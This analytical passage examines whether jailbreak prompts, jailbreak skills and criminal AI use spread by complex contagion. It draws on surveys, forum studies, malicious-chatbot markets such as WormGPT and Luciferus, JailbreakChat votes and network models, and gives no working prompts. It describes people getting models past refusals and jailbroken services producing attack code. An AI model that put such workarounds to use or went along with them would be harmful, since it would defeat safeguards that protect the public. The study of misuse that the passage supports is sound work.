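The largest recent counts come from the security company Flashpoint, whose *AI Threat Report* (2026) counted 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in October 2026, more than twice September's total, compared with 10,339 on Reddit. These adverts cover much more than jailbreaks, and Flashpoint warns that sellers repeat them across many channels. The company also adjusts its search terms over time, so the apparent growth is hard to interpret. A reader who sees one seller's advert in ten channels has heard from only one source, so millions of adverts may provide no social reinforcement.

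There may be far fewer jailbreaks than sellers advertising them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues of 212 services that sold jailbroken access to AI models, all of which relied on just eight underlying services. A jailbreak can therefore reach many customers while only a few people handle the prompt.

Hughes and colleagues searched a database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for signs of AI use. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption from it, and most adopters used mainstream products. They also said that the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack was overstated, because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

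## Do people need reinforcement before they use a jailbreak?

Someone who wants a jailbreak prompt can probably act on the first one they see, because copying and testing it takes a minute. It is more plausible that people need reinforcement before they learn to write jailbreaks, and most plausible that they need it before they decide to use AI for crime. No study has measured this for any of the three, so these judgments rest mainly on how well Centola and Macy's four reasons for needing reinforcement apply to each. They argued that other people's adoption can make an act more useful, credible, acceptable or exciting.

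### Who tries to get past a refusal

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults in June and July 2024, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a week. They report answers about refusals from 834 people, of whom 351 said a chatbot had refused to do something for them. About two-thirds of those, 231 people, had then tried to get the answer anyway, and half of the 231 had tried several times.

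Respondents who had tried jailbreaking a chatbot cited exploring its limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and finding specific information (120) about equally often, and they could give more than one reason. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another felt that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried (32% against 16%), and people who thought they knew a lot about chatbots tried more often than others. However, neither trait predicted jailbreaking once Grosse and Ebert considered several traits together.

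None of these motives depends on anyone else jailbreaking. But the survey did not ask where people had learned what to try, and its definition of jailbreaking is broad enough to include just rewording a question. The survey is most useful as a baseline, because it suggests that many people push back against a refusal of their own accord.

Getting past a refusal may not take much sophistication either. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on 2,224,629 chatbot conversations from six public datasets, including two from events at the hacking conference DEF CON and one from a site where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations. The researchers analysed a sample of 103,981 conversations, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far software could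 compress the text. The differences between jailbreak attempts and ordinary conversations, or between successful and failed attempts, were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons and small in the other three.

Creo and colleagues defined a jailbreak by its content, counting a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if it also rated the chatbot's side as toxic. Someone who swears at a chatbot is therefore attempting a jailbreak, while someone who politely tricks it into explaining a crime may not be. About 110,000 conversations qualified as attempts, a third of them successful, but nobody knows how many involved any effort to get around a safeguard. Simply worded jailbreaks can also be hard to come up with, and the study has no data on which prompts the users had seen beforehand. It therefore gives only weak support to the idea that people can jailbreak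 chatbots without learning from others.

### Ready-made prompts

A jailbreak prompt does not become more useful as more people adopt it, and it may become less useful, because the developer is more likely to notice a popular prompt. That is why the Discord members whom Shen and colleagues observed asked each other to keep prompts off public platforms. On this count, seeing a second or third person adopt a prompt is a reason to use it sooner rather than wait for more adopters.

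The social acceptability of jailbreaking should not matter much to someone deciding whether to use a jailbreak, because nobody else needs to know. The Facebook users who changed their profile pictures in 2013 did so in front of all their friends, whereas someone can paste a prompt into a chatbot in private. Posting a jailbreak is more public than using one, even under a pseudonym, so people may need more reinforcement before they post. If so, studies that count posts will overestimate how much reinforcement people need before they use a jailbreak.

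Excitement may play a part when people gather to try a new model, but the survey suggests that many of them find it entertaining to do alone.

That leaves credibility, which is usually why people wait for a second opinion about something that might not work. Someone with a jailbreak prompt can simply try it and see the chatbot's answer within seconds, whereas a doctor in the 1960s could not learn whether a new drug was any good by trying it once.

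The more readily people act on the first prompt they see, the less reinforcement can add. Imagine 100 forum readers, 10 of whom want a jailbreak. If half of those 10 try the first prompt they see, *p1* is 5%. Only 5 of the remaining 95 readers want a jailbreak, so even if a post by a second person persuades all 5, *p2* is just 5.3%. Wan and colleagues found that clustering helps only if *p2* is at least 1.9 times *p1*. In this example, that happens only if no more than about a third of the interested readers act on the first post. The one-third cut-off is approximate because their model treats everyone as equally easy to persuade. It also assumes that the second post doesn't make anyone newly interested.

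Two-thirds of survey respondents who had had a request refused tried to get past the refusal. If interested readers are as willing to try a prompt they are given, the share who act on the first post is well above a third, and clustering would not help the jailbreak spread.

### When a test is not enough

Trying a prompt once may not show whether it works, because chatbots can give different answers to the same input. A participant in an interview study described people who run the same prompt repeatedly and find that, say, 12 answers in 100 are toxic. Suppose a user thinks a prompt is equally likely to work 12% of the time or never. One failed attempt should lower the user's estimate of the chance that it ever works only from 50% to 47%. A user who gives up at that point might well try again after hearing that it worked for someone else.

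Many posted prompts also fail for most people. In Gasmi and colleagues' tests, altered versions of prompts from Discord produced harmful content in 3.9% of attempts on Claude models and 1.6% on OpenAI's. Even a truthful report is therefore less useful if it comes from someone who uses a different model. Prompts also stop working quickly. According to Hughes and colleagues, members of cybercrime forums complained from late 2024 onwards that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week.

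Whether people wait for reinforcement depends on how much they lose when a jailbreak fails. Suppose that 20% of the jailbreaks on a forum still work. A member who tries a working one has a 60% chance of posting that it works, and a member who tries a broken one has a 10% chance of posting the same thing, by mistake or as a joke. The chance that a prompt works is then 20% with no confirmation, 60% with one and 90% with two from different members. If people lose nothing when a prompt fails, a 20% chance is enough to justify spending a minute on it, and nobody needs to wait. But someone who would lose three times as much from a failure as they would gain from a success should wait until the chance exceeds 75%, which takes two confirmations, and would then behave like the people in Centola and Macy's model.

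The most likely penalty for using a jailbreak is losing an account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts on cybercrime forums, along with requests for help in evading bans. The trade suggests that bans inconvenience heavy users, but that they can replace a lost account. Someone experimenting on a free account has almost nothing to lose. An employee who tries a jailbreak on a work account risks much more, and so has a better reason to wait for other people's reports.

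### Learning to write jailbreaks

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the fullest account of how people learned to write jailbreaks. It is based on interviews with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. Some worked at Microsoft or Google, and others included an artist, a student and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. All of them shared their results openly and said they meant no harm.

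The researchers concluded that this was "a team effort". Many participants took ideas from other people's prompts, and some were anxious not to take credit for them. One thought the active group was at most a dozen people on Twitter, who kept ending up in the same group chats and reworking each other's ideas, "exactly like improv". Others found material on Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. Members of a company's professional testing team said they had begun with an academic framework, then started over and done what everyone on Twitter was doing.

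Much of this resembles complex contagion in a tight cluster, but the study cannot show how many people need a community to learn jailbreaking. Inie and colleagues found participants by approaching the most active people in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. That method was suitable for describing the activity, but it was very unlikely to reach someone who had worked everything out alone and told nobody.

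Of the four reasons, excitement fits the interviews best. Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and for some the fun was partly social. One participant, a former improv performer, said publishing the results and responding to the reactions was part of the play. Another challenged friends and family to get a chatbot to say forbidden things.

Jailbreaking was also more useful to each participant when others took part. A group chat about jailbreaks has little value if nobody else posts in it, and a clever result earns more credit if others understand why it is clever. About 100,000 people saw one participant's tweet about such a result.

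Disapproval does not seem to have been an obstacle. Only one of the 28 people remembered being criticised, in a single comment from someone who wished the recipient had not publicised jailbreaks. But all 28 had already decided to take part in public, so their experience doesn't show how many others stayed away because they feared disapproval.

The role of credibility is harder to judge. Participants could see at once whether a prompt worked, as can anyone who tries a ready-made one, but they could not see which of many possible ideas was worth their time. One mentioned learning "community heuristics", or rules of thumb. Hearing the same rule from several people who had tested it separately would be a good reason to trust it.

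There is also evidence that people can jailbreak models alone. A typical attack took the hobbyists between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and one described unintentionally spending an hour or two on solitary trial and error. Inie and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people of varied backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. People with no special training could do it, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often.

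The skill has probably become harder to learn since then. In the forum posts from the first half of 2026 that Hughes and colleagues read, jailbreaks grew more elaborate as developers blocked the easier ones. A beginner who could once have found a method in an afternoon might now need help.

### Contagion or teaching

Learning with other people's help is not necessarily a complex contagion, because one teacher may be enough. If one friend can teach someone to write jailbreaks over ten evenings, that is, in Wan and colleagues' terms, a simple contagion with a long time of influence. A skill that spreads this way could travel along a long tie, provided the tie is strong enough to last ten evenings.

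Teaching becomes a complex contagion if several teachers together achieve more than their separate efforts would predict. This could happen for a reason that is not among Centola and Macy's four. Suppose writing jailbreaks requires two pieces of knowledge, and each skilled contact passes on only one, chosen at random. One contact is never enough, two supply both pieces half of the time, and three do so 75% of the time. The learner needs several contacts because they teach different things, whether or not anyone's approval matters.

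A written guide removes this need, because a beginner can learn what dozens of people know from a single document. In late 2022 most of the knowledge was in screenshots scattered across several platforms, and several of the people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had responded by gathering examples into blog posts and repositories. But such collections go out of date. Inie and colleagues observed that specific techniques stopped working sooner than the broader strategies behind them, and that experienced participants relied heavily on intuition, which is difficult to write down. Broad strategies could therefore spread through guides, while up-to-date technique and judgement might still require regular contact with people who practise jailbreaking.

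Hughes and colleagues found surprisingly little coaching on cybercrime forums. They worked from 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Members often asked for jailbreaks and shared them, but the researchers did not find the joint work on prompts that sustains other AI communities, such as those for image generation, or a group of people teaching one another to prompt models for malware. They studied only forums that anyone can join and acknowledge that such groups may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Many members also may not have needed coaching. Some described jailbreaking as a form of social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into giving up information or access, which hackers knew long before chatbots.

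A skilled person can also sell the results of a skill without teaching it. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool for attacking computer systems on top of jailbroken Claude models. Any number of customers can use the tool without learning to jailbreak the models themselves.

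### Deciding to misuse AI

For someone who has never broken the law, committing a crime with AI is much more like joining a protest than copying a prompt. The risks are serious, friends may be appalled, and accomplices can make the act easier and more exciting. All four reasons for needing reinforcement could apply, but most of them concern the crime rather than the AI and would apply equally to someone considering telephone fraud.

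People who are already criminals need less reassurance. The groups that OpenAI banned were mostly adding AI to work they already did, and they may have adopted it for the same reasons as everyone else. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 2026 and found that members of cybercrime forums began using Claude for coding in large numbers from January, at about the same time as legitimate software developers. The simplest explanation is that the models had improved, which would account for adoption in both groups without any contagion between criminals.

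Acceptability still varies widely between groups on the same forums. Hackers have traditionally admired technical skill and looked down on "skids", beginners who run other people's tools without understanding them. Some members regarded AI coding as skid behaviour, and experienced users often mocked those who posted their attempts to write criminal tools with a chatbot. Others argued that AI coding was respectable if the user already had real skills. Hughes and colleagues report that by 2026 AI assistance had become normal on fraud forums but remained controversial on coding forums. A Sophos analysis of underground forums, described by Palmer (2026) in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, found that hostility also came from the fear that AI would take hackers' work away.

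Public mockery, which Centola and Macy's basic model leaves out, could make reinforcement necessary. Someone may have two contacts who have adopted an AI tool and praise it, and ten who ridicule it. If people respond to the balance of opinion, a criminal use of AI could spread quickly on a fraud forum and stall on a coding forum, even if both have the same number of adopters. A researcher who combined data from the two forums would risk mistaking the difference between them for reinforcement, a problem St-Onge and colleagues described.

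Forum members are often excited about "Dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as unrestricted, but this excitement has mostly spread talk. Members started long threads speculating about the products, and many asked for free access. Hughes and colleagues found hardly any posts describing success with the products, and reviews often called them useless. The researchers see the threads as a social activity that lets people feel part of a hacking community. An earlier study of 160 forum threads, which they summarise, also found little successful adoption of Dark AI and widespread scepticism. Successful criminals may keep quiet, but sellers would have good reason to publicise satisfied customers, so the near absence of success stories is some evidence that few people succeeded.

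### Buying from strangers

People who buy an unrestricted chatbot don't have to learn how to jailbreak one, but they have to trust the seller. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) investigated this market in 2023 for their paper *Malla*. Of the 212 services they studied, 14 were commercial products. The other 198 were public chatbots on the hosting sites Poe and FlowGPT, where anyone could find them with a search. The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT had an average of about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. One person can account for many uses, but figures this high suggest that many people were willing to try a free service without a recommendation from anyone they knew.

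The paid services were riskier. Lin and colleagues tried to obtain copies of all 14 and got nine, buying seven and receiving two for free. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing. Other people who bought WormGPT also got nothing. Complaints about scams involving four of the services appeared in forum discussions but never on the sellers' own listing pages, where several other products had consistently good reviews. A cautious buyer would therefore want to hear from several customers, preferably somewhere other than the seller's listing page.

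This clearly supports reinforcement through credibility, but it is only weak evidence that clustering matters, because a buyer can read independent customers' reports on a public forum without knowing any of those customers.

Some buyers evidently bought WormGPT without much reassurance. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, that its cryptocurrency addresses received between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Nobody knows how many buyers had read the complaints or knew a satisfied customer. Press coverage may have done more to attract them than other customers' opinions did, since journalists and security companies wrote about WormGPT at length. Its seller eventually closed it, blaming the media attention. Sellers can also reduce the need for references by offering a free trial copy, as the sellers of three of the 14 services did.

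Newer services present buyers with the same problem. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an advert for a chatbot called Luciferus on 24 August 2026. The seller's account was four months old and had 21 posts. The advert gave prices of $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website listed different plans at $22 to $47.14. Sophos could not verify the claim that Luciferus ran on the seller's own model, and suspected, with low confidence, that it used Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are good reasons to ask around before paying, although $22 is not much to lose. The cheapest version did supply code when Sophos asked for a program that would give an attacker control of someone else's computer, but the researchers did not run it.

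Sophos considers Luciferus more stable than a jailbreak because no AI company can patch it. Word of mouth could therefore have more time to spread it, even though buyers don't need to learn from others.

Several other sellers offer similar products. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes one marketed to cybercriminals. Todd reports that Kriminal.ai, which resells jailbroken access to Grok, appears in Google's search results and publishes its prices. A customer can therefore find it without belonging to a criminal network. False claims are common across the market. Kriminal.ai's seller denied that the service relied on a jailbreak, and Hughes and colleagues saw a marked rise in fake offers of Claude access from January 2026.

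Researchers disagree about how much such services draw in new criminals. *Devil's advocate?*, Sophos' report on Luciferus, argues that a chatbot without restrictions lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got little out of AI tools because they could not spot or correct the mistakes, and that ready-made criminal software was already easy to obtain. Sophos sells protection against such threats, but it also tested a more recent product than most of those discussed in the forum data. If Luciferus and its competitors work as advertised, the remaining barriers are mainly a lack of nerve and trust, where other people's example should matter most.

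### Likely values of p1 and p2

The table gives rough estimates for each case. The values of *p1* and *p2* are judgements, because nobody has measured how exposure to one or several adopters affects any of these behaviours.

| What spreads | Likely *p1* (judgement) | Likely *p2* (judgement) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made prompts | Low among all readers, but high among those who want a jailbreak | About the same as *p1*, or higher where failure is costly | Grosse and Ebert's survey, in which two-thirds of people who met a refusal tried to get past it |
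| Skill of writing jailbreaks | Low | Perhaps several times *p1*, if contacts know different things | Inie and colleagues' 28 interviews with people who were already active |
| Misuse by people new to crime | Very low | Many times *p1*, but probably still low | Hughes and colleagues' forum posts, and Lin and colleagues' attempts to buy 14 services |

The estimates for misuse are a problem for the theory, because even strong reinforcement does not spread a behaviour if *p2* remains small. In the earlier example of a clustered ring with eight contacts per person, *p2* had to be at least a third. Few people are that likely to commit a crime, however many of their friends do it. Misuse might therefore spread by complex contagion only within groups whose members are already nearly willing.

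## Is there a social network on anonymous and ranked platforms?

Few of the places where people share jailbreaks have the kind of social network that Centola and Macy assumed. Their model requires contacts whom a person can tell apart, and ties that last long enough for a second contact to add to the effect of the first. Small Discord servers have both, but imageboards have neither, and ranked lists of prompts show a number instead of contacts. Complex contagion could still occur on these platforms, but it would depend more on whether several endorsements reach the same readers than on whether a person's contacts know each other.

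### Who can recognise whom

The imageboard 4chan fits the theory about as poorly as a platform can. In *4chan and /b/*, Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2011) recorded two weeks of activity on its busiest board in the summer of 2010, about 5.6 million posts in 480,000 threads. Just over 90% of the posts carried the default name, Anonymous. The site has no accounts, so anyone can post under a name that someone else has used. A password-based code lets users prove that they wrote several posts, but only about 5% of posts had one, and a joke in which many people shared the same code inflated that figure.

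Threads also disappear quickly. A new thread starts at the top of the first page and sinks as other threads appear or receive replies, and the site deletes it when it drops off the fifteenth page. The median thread lasted 3.9 minutes and spent five seconds on the first page. If two people praise the same jailbreak in separate threads an hour apart, a reader who visits for 20 minutes can't see both unless one thread lasts far longer than usual.

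Some threads stay visible longer than others because each reply moves a thread back to the top. The longest-lived thread in the data lasted 6.2 hours, while 43% of threads got no reply. A jailbreak that several users confirm would therefore stay in view longer, and more people would try it even if every reader needed only one person's word. This effect would be hard to distinguish from reinforcement in the record.

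Users also save material to their own computers and repost it later. In Wan and colleagues' terms, the time of influence is a few minutes for a post but could be years for a person with a saved file. When a prompt appears for the third time, the person posting it may therefore be the same one who posted it before.

Anonymity doesn't remove all social influence. Bernstein and colleagues think it probably strengthens attachment to the group as a whole, and regulars show they belong by using slang and knowing which images are in fashion. A board's general tone could therefore make jailbreaking seem normal even to readers who couldn't name anyone who does it. Bernstein and colleagues' figures are old and come from an unusually fast board, so readers may be more likely to see a second endorsement on slower boards.

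Reddit accounts have lasting names, so readers can count how many accounts recommend a prompt, although one person can run several. But people subscribe to boards rather than to individual members, and most of the accounts in Shen and colleagues' data shared only one jailbreak, so a reader would seldom have seen a jailbreak from the same person before. The comments under a post probably matter more. If ten people comment that a prompt works, a reader has ten sources without any earlier tie to them.

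Small Discord servers fit complex contagion theory best, because members keep their names, talk repeatedly and can learn whose advice is good. A server with thousands of members is more like a subreddit, since most members have probably never exchanged messages with each other.

The table sums up how far each kind of platform meets the theory's assumptions. The last column is a judgement about where reinforcement would come from, if people need it.

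| Platform | Lasting ties? | Can readers tell sources apart? | Likely source of reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imageboards | No | Rarely | Replies in the same thread |
| Subreddits | To the board more than to its members | Yes, by account name | Comments and votes |
| Discord servers | Yes, in small ones | Yes | Regular members |
| Ranked prompt sites | No | No, they see only a total | The vote count |
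| Widely followed accounts | Yes, but one-way | Yes, but there is only one | Replies and reposts |

### Four leaked vouchers

An accident in the coupon experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a public post can reach far more people than a friendship network. A few customers posted their voucher codes to an online community, where people with no tie to them could use the codes. Because every code was unique, the researchers could trace the leak to four codes, each with 10 to 50 times as many activations as the others.

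The leak threatened the experiment because if two friends had each taken a code from the same web page, one would have seemed to have persuaded the other. Lee and colleagues therefore dropped every pair in which either person had used a leaked code, which cut the sample by 5%, from 2,640,711 to 2,502,187.

This was possible in the coupon study because the codes were traceable and most of the relevant spread happened between friends. Jailbreak prompts have no such codes, and people post many of them publicly from the start. Public posts, which were contamination in the coupon study, could be most of the data in a study of jailbreaks.

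A public, copyable item can spread between people who aren't friends because the person who posts it doesn't choose who receives it, and one reader's use doesn't leave less for others. A reader who can test it for free doesn't need to be connected to the poster or trust them.

The condition for a contagion to keep going also differs here. In Wan and colleagues' model, every adopter influences the same number of contacts. On a forum, most people who use a prompt never post it, but those who do may reach thousands. Suppose a post has 2,000 readers, 1% of them use the prompt, and 5% of those users post it somewhere new. Each post then leads to 20 users and, on average, one further post, which is just enough to sustain the spread without anyone needing to see the prompt twice. If each post reached only 65 people, the average number of contacts in the coupon study, about 31% of them would have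 to use the prompt to sustain the spread.

The leaked vouchers don't prove that one exposure was enough for the people who used them. Other community members may have replied that the vouchers worked, and the researchers had no record of what each person read before using one.

### A ranking in place of contacts

A newcomer to a ranked site can see what earlier visitors preferred without knowing any of them. JailbreakChat, where users voted on jailbreak prompts, listed the prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Users had to log in to vote and could change their votes later, so a prompt that stopped working could lose votes.

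Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, recovered part of the site's history from 188 Internet Archive snapshots dated 26 February to 27 December 2023. They kept 76 prompts that people could combine with any request. They wanted to test software that detects jailbreaks, so they needed a realistic guess at which prompts people would have used each day.

For this, the researchers assumed two kinds of user. Novices choose a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes, because they are most likely to come across well-known prompts. Experienced users follow trends, so they choose with probability proportional to how fast a prompt is gaining votes, and they never choose one that is losing them. The researchers drew ten prompts for each day, and each draw was equally likely to follow either rule.

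Three invented prompts show how the model works.

| Prompt | Net votes | Change per day | Chosen by novices | Chosen by experienced users | Chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | −5 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 300 | +10 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| C | 100 | +30 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

Prompt A is losing votes, perhaps because a patch has broken it, and experienced users have already abandoned it. If the votes keep changing at this pace for ten days, A will have 550 votes and B and C will have 400 each. Novices will still choose A about 41% of the time, more often than either of the others. A ranking by total votes can therefore keep leading novices to a prompt after experienced users have abandoned it.

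Piet and colleagues assumed these rules and had no data on what visitors chose. Everyone in the model uses some prompt, so votes affect which prompt people pick but not whether they try a jailbreak. The novices' rule also excludes reinforcement, because every vote adds the same weight. Novices are twice as likely to choose a prompt with 600 votes as one with 300. With reinforcement, a prompt's appeal would rise faster than its vote total. If it rose with the square of the total, for example, novices would choose A 78% of the time, B 20% and C 2%.

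The archived votes might help show which rule is closer to the truth, but not in the form the researchers used. They treated the day a prompt's net votes peaked as the day it first appeared, and ignored all earlier votes. This makes sense for simulating the arrival of popular jailbreaks, but it removes the rise in votes, which a study of contagion needs.

Researchers could check the original snapshots to see whether prompts gained votes faster after passing a certain total. The snapshots are unevenly spaced, so a sudden early rise could fall between two of them. Prompts with more votes also appeared higher on the page, where more people would see them, so faster growth would not prove that the votes had persuaded anyone.

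### Whether a vote total counts as reinforcement

A reader can learn about many adopters at once from a vote total. Someone who doubts that a prompt works should find 50 votes from people who tested it separately at least as convincing as two friends. The best evidence that such totals influence people comes from an experiment with music.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero. If the counts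 had no influence, each song should have done about equally well in every world.

The worlds diverged, and downloads were more unequal in all eight than among people who saw no counts. The songs most popular among people who saw no counts rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so a high download count couldn't make a song easier to find. People still favoured songs with high counts, so the counts influenced their choices. In the second version, the songs appeared in one column with the most downloaded at the top, and outcomes became more unequal and less predictable. JailbreakChat resembled the second version, in which a high total determines what people see first and may also persuade them.

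The participants had no ties to one another, yet their choices influenced later participants. If people want reinforcement before they use a jailbreak, a ranked site can provide it without clustering, because the hundredth visitor sees the same total whether or not the first 99 knew each other.

The experiment doesn't show that the influence was complex contagion, because people might have responded to each extra download in the same way as to the first. Totals also can't always replace contacts. They are useful evidence about whether a prompt works, but not about what a person's own friends would think, so 600 anonymous votes would give little reassurance to someone who hesitates to commit a crime.

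Displayed totals can also be false. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts ran another music market with 12,207 participants and inverted the displayed popularity of the songs, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. Fake votes for a jailbreak would probably lose their effect sooner, because a user can find out within seconds that a prompt has failed, and there is no such test for whether a song is bad.

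Much may depend on how a site uses its votes. In a later experiment, reported in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues found that social influence does not inherently make outcomes unpredictable. A site that ranked jailbreaks by recent reports of success, for instance, might send far fewer beginners to prompts that no longer work than one that ranked them by total votes.

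### One publisher and many readers

A widely followed account has lasting ties to its readers, but it is a single source for all of them. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson, Hofman and Watts, 2016) proposed a way to distinguish this kind of broadcast from spread between individuals. The method is to draw a tree of who passed an item to whom and average the number of steps between every pair of people in it. If 100 people copy a jailbreak from one account, most pairs are two steps apart, and the average is 1.98. If the same 101 people pass it along a chain, the average is 34.

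They applied this measure to about a billion cases of sharing on Twitter, including news stories, videos, images and petitions. Popular items spread in every way between the two extremes, but the measure was typically low and did not increase with popularity. An item's popularity depended mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast.

If jailbreaks spread in the same way, the number of people an account reaches will often matter more than how its followers are connected. But these trees can't rule out reinforcement. Each person in a tree has only one source, so someone who saw an item from five accounts before sharing it looks the same as someone who saw it once.

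A broadcast can even make reinforcement easier. Suppose an account shows a jailbreak to 100,000 followers, and 100 of them try it and each recommend it to 50 other followers. If those ties are random, about 4,900 people will hear of it from a second source, because the broadcast already reached them all. Without the broadcast, few of them would have heard of it from more than one person.

The publisher also decides whether a jailbreak circulates at all. Pliny the Liberator, an X account known for breaking the safeguards of new models, has published some jailbreaks and withheld others. In August 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models and announced a $500,000 challenge for researchers who identified new risks in them. According to Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), Pliny announced a successful jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it privately to OpenAI.

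In July 2026, Pliny withheld a universal jailbreak. By then, finding one could lead to a model being taken offline. That month, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, and described this as the same pattern that had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

If Pliny decided not to post a prompt, neither the reinforcement threshold nor the clustering of Pliny's followers could have affected how many of them copied it. Such a decision matters more when the jailbreak is hard to find. If hundreds of people could discover it, one of them will probably post it anyway, but if only a few could, their choices may determine whether it spreads at all. In that case, a model of how readers respond to one another leaves out the most important step, which is the decision to post.

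### Groups in place of ties

The most promising way to repair the theory is to study groups as well as ties between pairs of people. *Simplicial models of social contagion* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which people can adopt a behaviour in two ways. Each contact who has adopted it has a chance of persuading a person individually, as in a simple contagion. If two members of a group of three have adopted it, the group also has a separate chance of persuading the third. Three friends who only message one another in pairs don't have this second route, even though they all know each other. Adopters can also give up the behaviour, as people give up a jailbreak they no longer need.

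If everyone mixes evenly, two numbers determine what happens. The strength of individual persuasion, *a*, is the average number of people an adopter persuades one by one before giving up the behaviour, while adopters are still rare. The strength of group persuasion, *b*, is the corresponding number for groups. If *r* is the share of people who have adopted, and the unit of time is the average time for which people keep up the behaviour, the share changes at the rate

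−*r* + *ar*(1 − *r*) + *br*²(1 − *r*).

The first term counts people who give up, the second counts people persuaded by individuals, and the third counts people persuaded by groups. The third term contains *r*² because both other members of a group must have adopted.

Iacopini and colleagues simulated a case with *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 2.5. Each adopter individually persuades fewer than one other person, so the behaviour would die out without groups. The table applies the formula to different starting points, with gains and losses in percentage points per unit of time.

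| Share who have adopted | Loss | Gain through individuals | Gain through groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6.75 | 2.25 | Falls |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 8 | Balanced |
| 30% | 30 | 15.75 | 15.75 | Rises |
| 50% | 50 | 18.75 | 31.25 | Balanced |
| 60% | 60 | 18 | 36 | Falls |

The behaviour needs a critical mass of 20%. It dies out if its initial share is below that and settles at 50% if its initial share is above it. This tipping point exists only when *b* is greater than 1 and *a* lies between 2√*b* − *b* and 1, here about 0.66 to 1. If *a* is lower, the behaviour always dies out, and if *a* is higher, a handful of adopters can be enough to start it.

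On a small Discord server, a jailbreak technique might fail to spread several times when two or three members try it, then catch on after a larger group of practised users joins. A researcher who had only the posts might conclude that the technique had improved, when only the number of people using it had changed.

Iacopini and colleagues also simulated the model on records of face-to-face contact in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. A tipping point appeared in all four when group persuasion was strong. Because the contagion was simulated, these results don't show how often real behaviours spread through groups in this way, let alone online.

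The model also suits some online groups better than others. *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks* (2026), a review of such models, notes that they describe cohesive groups, such as circles of friends and committees, rather than loosely connected individuals. The models assume that every smaller set of people within a group also interacts. A server with 1,000 members contains 499,500 pairs, most of whom have probably never spoken to each other. Treating the regulars in one channel as a group would be more reasonable.

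To model an imageboard thread, researchers would have to drop the assumption that the members of a group also have separate ties to each other. Iacopini and colleagues point out that their model can be extended to hypergraphs, networks in which a group, such as a thread full of strangers, can exist without those ties.

Thinking in terms of groups also gives clustering a meaning on platforms without friendships. Suppose two boards have 1,000 readers each and no readers in common, *p1* is 1% and *p2* is 5%. If two people post a jailbreak on the same board and everyone there reads both posts, about 60 readers will use it. If they post on different boards, about 20 will. Without reinforcement, about 20 would use it either way, and posting on both boards would have the advantage of starting the jailbreak in two places. Wan and colleagues found the same trade-off between reach and reinforcement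 on networks, but here it depends on where people post rather than whom they know.

### Influence between communities

Researchers can estimate how much one community influences another without identifying any users. Zannettou and colleagues did this for memes in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018), following about 12,600 groups of similar images across five communities: 4chan's politics board /pol/, the Reddit board The_Donald, the rest of Reddit, Twitter and the social network Gab.

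They fitted a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which every event temporarily raises the chance of further events, to each group of images. Each community has a background rate of posts, which covers new memes and those that people bring in from elsewhere, and a weight for its effect on each of the other communities. A weight of 1.2 from Twitter to Reddit means that each post on Twitter leads to an average of 1.2 extra posts on Reddit. When a post appears, the model divides the credit for it between the background rate and recent posts. Credit also extends along chains, so /pol/ gets some if a meme passes from there to Twitter and people on Twitter then share it further.

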